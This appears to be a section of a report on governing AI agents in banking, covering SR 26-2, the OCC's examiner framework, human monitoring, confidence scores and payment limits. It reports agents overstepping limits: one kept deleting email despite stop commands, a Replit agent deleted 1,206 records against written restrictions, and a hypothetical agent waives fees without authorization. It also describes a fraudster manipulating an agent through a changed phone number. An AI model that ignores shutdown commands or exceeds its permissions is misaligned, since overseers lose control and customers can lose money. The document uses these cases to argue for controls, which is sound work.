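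About 79 people, or 34.35% of respondents, named kill-switch protocols as their bank's weakest area of incident response, but published accounts increasingly overstated this finding. Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) described these respondents as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline then combined the two most common answers and claimed that 72% of banks lacked kill switches and failure reporting, although the figure was a share of respondents, not banks. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a post by a company that sells risk management software, went further and claimed that nearly three in four banks were not confident they could shut down a malfunctioning model or tell a regulator what went wrong.

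In a survey by the consultancy Grant Thornton, only 18% of banks were fully confident in their AI governance and controls (*Banking insights*, 2026). The survey asked about controls in general, so a bank that is less than fully confident may still have a stop switch that works. A regulator would learn more by asking banks when they last used their stop switch and how long it took.

### Can a firm plan for a failure it did not anticipate?

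One objection to detailed response plans is that they cover only failures somebody has already imagined. Knight's experience supports this, since its new checklist item for test data did not help with an old function on a forgotten server. A long plan can also slow people down if they spend the first half hour deciding which chapter applies.

A firm can contain harm and compensate people even if it did not predict the cause. A limit on Knight's total positions would have worked equally well against old code, bad data or a typing error. The online lender can stop paying out loans whether the fault is in its model, its form or the credit bureau's data.

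This reply is convincing for containment if something triggers containment, but a small error that lasts for years, like Wells Fargo's, may never breach a limit. The reply is weaker for remediation because the list of people to pay often depends on the cause, even if the method of paying them does not. Wells Fargo's first review missed customers because it covered only one of several errors. Staff can rely less on knowing the cause if they recalculate a sample of decisions from the original documents instead of searching only for the known fault.

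The first part of the lender's plan should therefore fit on one page and list the limits, the people who can act on them, the fallback and the records to copy. The lender can rehearse the plan by telling staff only that approvals have fallen to 45% and that nobody knows why.

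## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

A language model, the best-known kind of generative AI, learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, so it answers in sentences rather than with a probability of default. An agent, usually built around a language model, uses other software to carry out a task in several steps.

Suppose a bank's fraud model puts a hold on a customer's $300 transfer. An agent reads her account history, texts her to ask whether she made the transfer, and interprets her reply. It then releases the transfer, keeps the hold, or passes the case to an analyst. The bank still has to decide who owns the release, when an analyst should see the case, and what happens if the agent does something unexpected, but the methods that suit a credit model are less reliable for an agent like this.

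### Why the earlier answers weaken

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same question. The online lender's credit model gives an applicant 7% every time it scores the same file, but a language model that assessed the file ten times might recommend approval eight times and refusal twice, with different reasons each time. Whether the applicant is approved could then depend on which answer the lender happened to use.

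Random variation in a language model's answers also makes it harder to find the people a fault has affected. With a credit model, the lender can rerun past decisions with the fault removed and see which ones change. If a language model changes its answer on 2% of files by chance, rerunning 10,000 applications will change about 200 decisions even if there was no fault. The lender therefore has to keep the original answer and everything the model received.

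The supplier can also replace the model. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for such systems. A lender may need a year to learn whether borrowers approved in March will default. If the supplier changes the model in June, those results apply to a model the lender no longer uses. The head of lending is accountable for the change, even though she may not have known about it.

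An agent's errors can accumulate over several steps. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the agent completes a five-step task without error about 90% of the time and a 20-step task about 67% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, because an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it.

In a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that people authorize a task while software checks individual operations, and both may miss a harmful sequence of operations. For example, a fraudster could ask the bank's agent to update a customer's phone number. The agent then texts the new number to confirm a payment, receives "yes" and releases the hold. Each step looks sensible, but together they let the fraudster approve a fraudulent payment.

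### What SR 26-2 leaves out

The American agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance in a footnote. The footnote, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), describes these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that the excluded tools are still subject to the general expectations that apply to banks. It adds that the agencies planned to seek public comment on model risk management, including banks' use of these tools.

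The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns about agents on their own. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. A rise from 10 cases to 108 would be about the same percentage increase, so the figure is of little use for estimating how often a bank should expect to be sued.

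American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* sides with the agencies, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. This is a fair reason to avoid detailed rules, but it doesn't explain why the agencies couldn't apply basic advice, such as stating a system's purpose and testing it before use. The exclusion may have mattered less than the critics feared, because SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers.

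The OCC and the Federal Reserve were also already discussing AI in every routine examination, without waiting for new guidance, according to a Reuters report cited in Tolomia (2026) and based on three people with knowledge of the matter. At that stage, examiners were mainly gathering facts.

### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its examiners with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not machines more capable than people. American federal agencies adopted the term after an executive order that autumn.

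The framework covers everyday uses of AI in banking, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC (2026)). It creates no new requirements. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and that departing from it is not in itself grounds for a matter requiring attention. An examiner who objected to an agent would still have to meet the tests the OCC and the FDIC set in August. But banks can get a good idea from the framework of what examiners may ask.

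Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from an agent's failure or misuse increases. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 generally excludes deterministic rules, so it would probably not count the rules-based agent as a model.

The OCC's supervisory framework groups 16 components under six pillars. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what each pillar covers, and the right-hand column below shows how each pillar applies to the fraud-hold agent.

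| Pillar | What it covers | Example for the fraud-hold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may release a transfer but not change a phone number |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | The bank may not recover money it releases to a fraudster |
| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Payment software rejects any release above a set amount |
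| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The head of fraud owns the agent, and a duty manager watches it |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures, recovers and keeps operating | Analysts take over the most urgent holds |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | A tester tries to trick the agent every month |

The OCC also gives examples of four risk tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out in full. They are illustrations, not mandatory classifications.

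| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with some autonomy; large impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
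| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

The same language model can be in different tiers at the same bank. It could be in Tier 3 if it summarizes an applicant's documents for an underwriter, but it would be in Tier 1 if it approves her loan in real time. Coding assistants appear in both Tier 2 and Tier 4, depending on whether they help change internal code or access to data.

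National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC provides no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. This allows for judgment, but it also lets a manager who wants to launch quickly argue for a lower tier. Someone with no stake in the launch should therefore approve the classification.

The UK's Mills Review described five levels of AI autonomy. Such a scale is useful for recording how much an agent does by itself, but a bank also needs to consider what the agent can affect. A fully autonomous agent that files old newsletters could be almost harmless, while one that needs a person's approval for every $1 million transfer could still cause a great deal of damage if the person approves transfers too quickly.

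### Reviewers who have time to object

The OCC's framework covers a human-in-the-loop, who approves each action, and a human-on-the-loop, who monitors the system. Both need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject an action or stop the system. According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC warns against reducing the role to "a nominal click". An analyst who approves 600 releases in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, which may be enough to read the agent's summary but not to check it.

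Monitoring can fail in the same way. If the agent clears 300 holds in the ten minutes after a system outage, the duty manager has an average of two seconds to check each one and stop any mistake. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has recognized that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions does not scale. The Board also noted that some of the agents' mistakes may not be feasible to remedy.

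A monitor also needs a stop switch that works even if the agent doesn't follow commands. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent access to her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite several commands to stop, until she ended the process manually. The bank's switch should therefore cut off the agent's access to the payment system rather than send the agent an instruction.

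### When a reasonable result is still a failure

The OCC suggests that an action outside a system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result "appears reasonable". Suppose the fraud-hold agent detects that a hold caused a customer to miss a bill and waives her $35 late fee. An employee might well have done the same, but nobody authorized the agent to waive fees, and it could use the same access to waive 10,000 of them.

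The bank should treat the agent's unapproved action as a failure even though it helped the customer. If the bank reacted only to bad results, it would discover excessive permissions only after they had caused harm. It should remove the agent's access to fees, or properly approve and test that use. It doesn't have to charge the customer the $35 again or shut the agent down.

This approach requires a precise statement of purpose. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests describing boundaries in terms a bank can test. "Helps customers with fraud alerts" is too vague to show whether the agent should have waived the fee. Software can check every release against a rule such as "May release transfers of up to $500 to people the customer has paid before." The statement can also specify when the agent must ask a person or decline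 to act.

### Agents that belong to someone else

When a supplier runs the agent, Mayer Brown recommends putting these limits in the contract as a delegation of authority, which states what the supplier may and may not do with the agent. The contract should match the bank's inventory, because a contract that permits refunds would undermine an inventory entry that forbids them. The supplier should also report any action outside the agreed authority, even if it is too small to entitle the bank to compensation.

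National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists other points the OCC encourages banks to consider, including advance notice of material changes, responsibility for errors that harm customers, and the right to test, restrict or end the use of a system. The supplier may depend on a language model from another company with which the bank has no contract. If that company gives the supplier only three days' notice of a change, the supplier can't reliably give the bank the 30 days it promised.

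These expectations may change. The OCC proposed guidance on third-party risk in September and extended the comment period in November (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026).

Customers also use their own agents, which the bank does not control. Suppose a customer asks her AI assistant to book a hotel, and it sends a $900 deposit that she didn't expect. When the bank's fraud-hold agent texts her about the payment, she may honestly reply that she did not make it. Crowell & Moring explain that giving an assistant access to an account does not settle whether a disputed transfer was authorized under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic fund transfers. The answer can depend on her instructions, how the assistant got access and who operates it. The fraud-hold agent should pass such cases to a person.

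### Putting mistakes right

A bank's usual alarms may not detect an agent's mistakes, because the software can take harmful actions without any technical fault. The OCC mentions false statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that, after such a failure, the OCC suggests a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that it has finished remedying that harm.

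Finding every affected customer is harder when the mistake is in a conversation. If the fraud-hold agent told some customers that an urgent transfer was free when it cost $25, no database field would record the false promise. The bank would have to search the messages for that promise, however it was worded, and then separate customers who paid the fee from those who never made a transfer. The National Law Review recommends having a plan to suspend agents, revoke their access, preserve prompts and activity logs, and reverse unauthorized actions.

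The UK's FCA thinks incident reporting should cover serious AI failures and near-misses. For example, if the agent tries to release a $20,000 transfer to a fraudster and a $500 limit blocks it, nobody loses money. But the attempt shows that someone deceived the agent, and the next attempt might be for $499, which the limit would allow. A bank that recorded only losses would miss this warning. Banks would also need a threshold for what counts as serious, or staff would soon be reporting every blocked action.

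### What can stand in for a confidence score?

A bank could get a confidence score for the fraud-hold agent in four main ways. Whichever it used, it would have to test the scores against real outcomes, as the lender did with its reliability table.

**Stated confidence** is the simplest measure of a model's certainty. The bank prompts the language model for the probability that a payment is legitimate, and the model outputs "95%". But the model generates that number as text, and nothing guarantees that 95% of payments given that score are legitimate. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested several leading models on difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence. Their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points, mostly because they gave wrong answers with high confidence. The researchers had selected questions that earlier models got wrong, so the errors would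 probably be smaller on routine work.

Newer models that write out their reasoning may do better. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared them with similar models that do not, and found them better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. They may still not be accurate enough to release money.

**Agreement across repeated samples** uses the variation in a model's answers. The bank asks the same question ten times and counts how often the model recommends release. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) groups answers by meaning, so that "release it" and "the payment looks fine" count as the same answer. It then calculates

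H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If nine agree it is 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. The method is good at detecting answers that the model makes up differently each time. It can't detect a consistent mistake, so if a fraudster has changed the phone number on the customer's file, all ten answers may wrongly recommend release.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. The bank could compare the probability of "release" with that of "hold". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that these probabilities were very well calibrated, with an error of 0.007, on a set of multiple-choice questions before the company trained the model to be a helpful assistant. After that training, the error rose about tenfold, to 0.074. Some suppliers do not provide token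 probabilities. The probabilities can also mislead when the model writes its reasoning first. Once it has written "the customer confirmed the payment", the next word may be "release" with a probability of almost 100%, even if the customer confirmed nothing.

**Separate checkers** test the agent's work. A second language model can look for errors, but it may make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A simpler check is often better. Ordinary software can confirm that the customer's reply came from a phone number that has been on her file for at least 30 days, which would stop the fraudster who had just changed the number.

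None of these studies tested fraud holds, and suppliers have since released newer models, so the bank needs its own test. It can get results faster than a lender can, because customers often report fraud within weeks. It could run the agent on 1,000 old holds with known outcomes and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. If only 90% of the payments that the agent rated 99% safe were legitimate, the bank should not use the 99% figure.

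### Limits or a confidence threshold?

The bank could let its agent release any payment that meets a confidence threshold, or it could limit what the agent can release. A confidence threshold alone ignores the amount at stake. If a payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent and the bank can't recover the money, releasing $300 loses the bank $3 on average, while releasing $10,000 loses it $100. If an analyst's review costs $10, only the $300 payment is worth releasing without a review.

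To compare the policies, suppose the bank has 2,000 holds a month on payments under $500, averaging $300, and 200 on payments averaging $10,000. In both groups, 10% are fraudulent. When the confidence score works, it marks three-quarters of each group as safe, and only 1% of those are fraudulent. When it fails, perhaps after a change by the supplier, it still marks three-quarters as safe, but at random. The example assumes that analysts make no mistakes, which makes every policy that uses them look better than it would be in practice.

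| Policy | Monthly cost if the score works | Monthly cost if the score fails |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts review every hold | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Limit only: agent releases every payment under $500 | $62,000 | $62,000 |
| Confidence only: agent releases every payment marked safe | $25,000 | $200,500 |
| Both: agent releases payments under $500 that are marked safe | $11,500 | $52,000 |

The limit alone is expensive because it applies equally to honest and fraudulent $300 payments, which is the best argument for a confidence score. But even when the score works, using it alone costs slightly more than having no agent, because the few large frauds it misses cost $15,000. Using both the limit and the score is cheapest while the score works. If the score fails, using both costs about a quarter as much as using the score alone, but the bank would have been better off keeping its analysts.

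The $500 limit also makes honest customers with large payments wait for an analyst. If the delay costs each of them $50, reviewing the 150 large payments marked safe adds about $7,400 a month in costs, which is less than the $13,500 the bank saves by reviewing them.

Limits also don't depend on the agent's account of its own reliability, and they can cover a series of actions. A fraudster could avoid a limit of $500 per payment by splitting $20,000 into 40 payments, so the bank should also limit the total for each customer and for each day. With both controls, the agent would normally release about $15,000 a day. A daily limit of $20,000 would cap the loss from a day's releases, even if all of them were fraudulent.

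The limits have to be in software that the agent cannot change. Huang recounts a Fortune report about an investor who used a coding agent from the software company Replit and wrote his key restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. An agent may not follow an instruction, but a payment system that rejects releases above $500 works regardless of what the agent does. The OCC suggests similar controls for agents, such as giving them only the access they need and limiting how many actions they can take in a given time.

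The limits should also depend on whether a payment can be reversed. The bank could let the agent release a larger payment if the money stays recoverable for two hours and an analyst checks the payment in that time. A long hold can also harm a customer, so the agent's authority to keep a payment on hold should expire after a set time, such as 24 hours, and a person should then have to review it.

Financial limits do not cover every kind of harm. An agent could reveal a customer's address to a violent former partner without moving any money. The bank has to control this risk by restricting what the agent can see and send, and neither an amount limit nor a high confidence score is a substitute.

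For the fraud-hold agent, the bank should first limit the size of the payments the agent can release, and use its confidence score only within that limit. The agent can send a $300 payment to an analyst when its confidence is low, but it should never release a $10,000 payment, however high its confidence. When the supplier changes the model, the bank's analysts should decide all releases until the new version has passed the test on old holds. If the bank doesn't have enough analysts for that, it could temporarily lower the limit to $100 instead.
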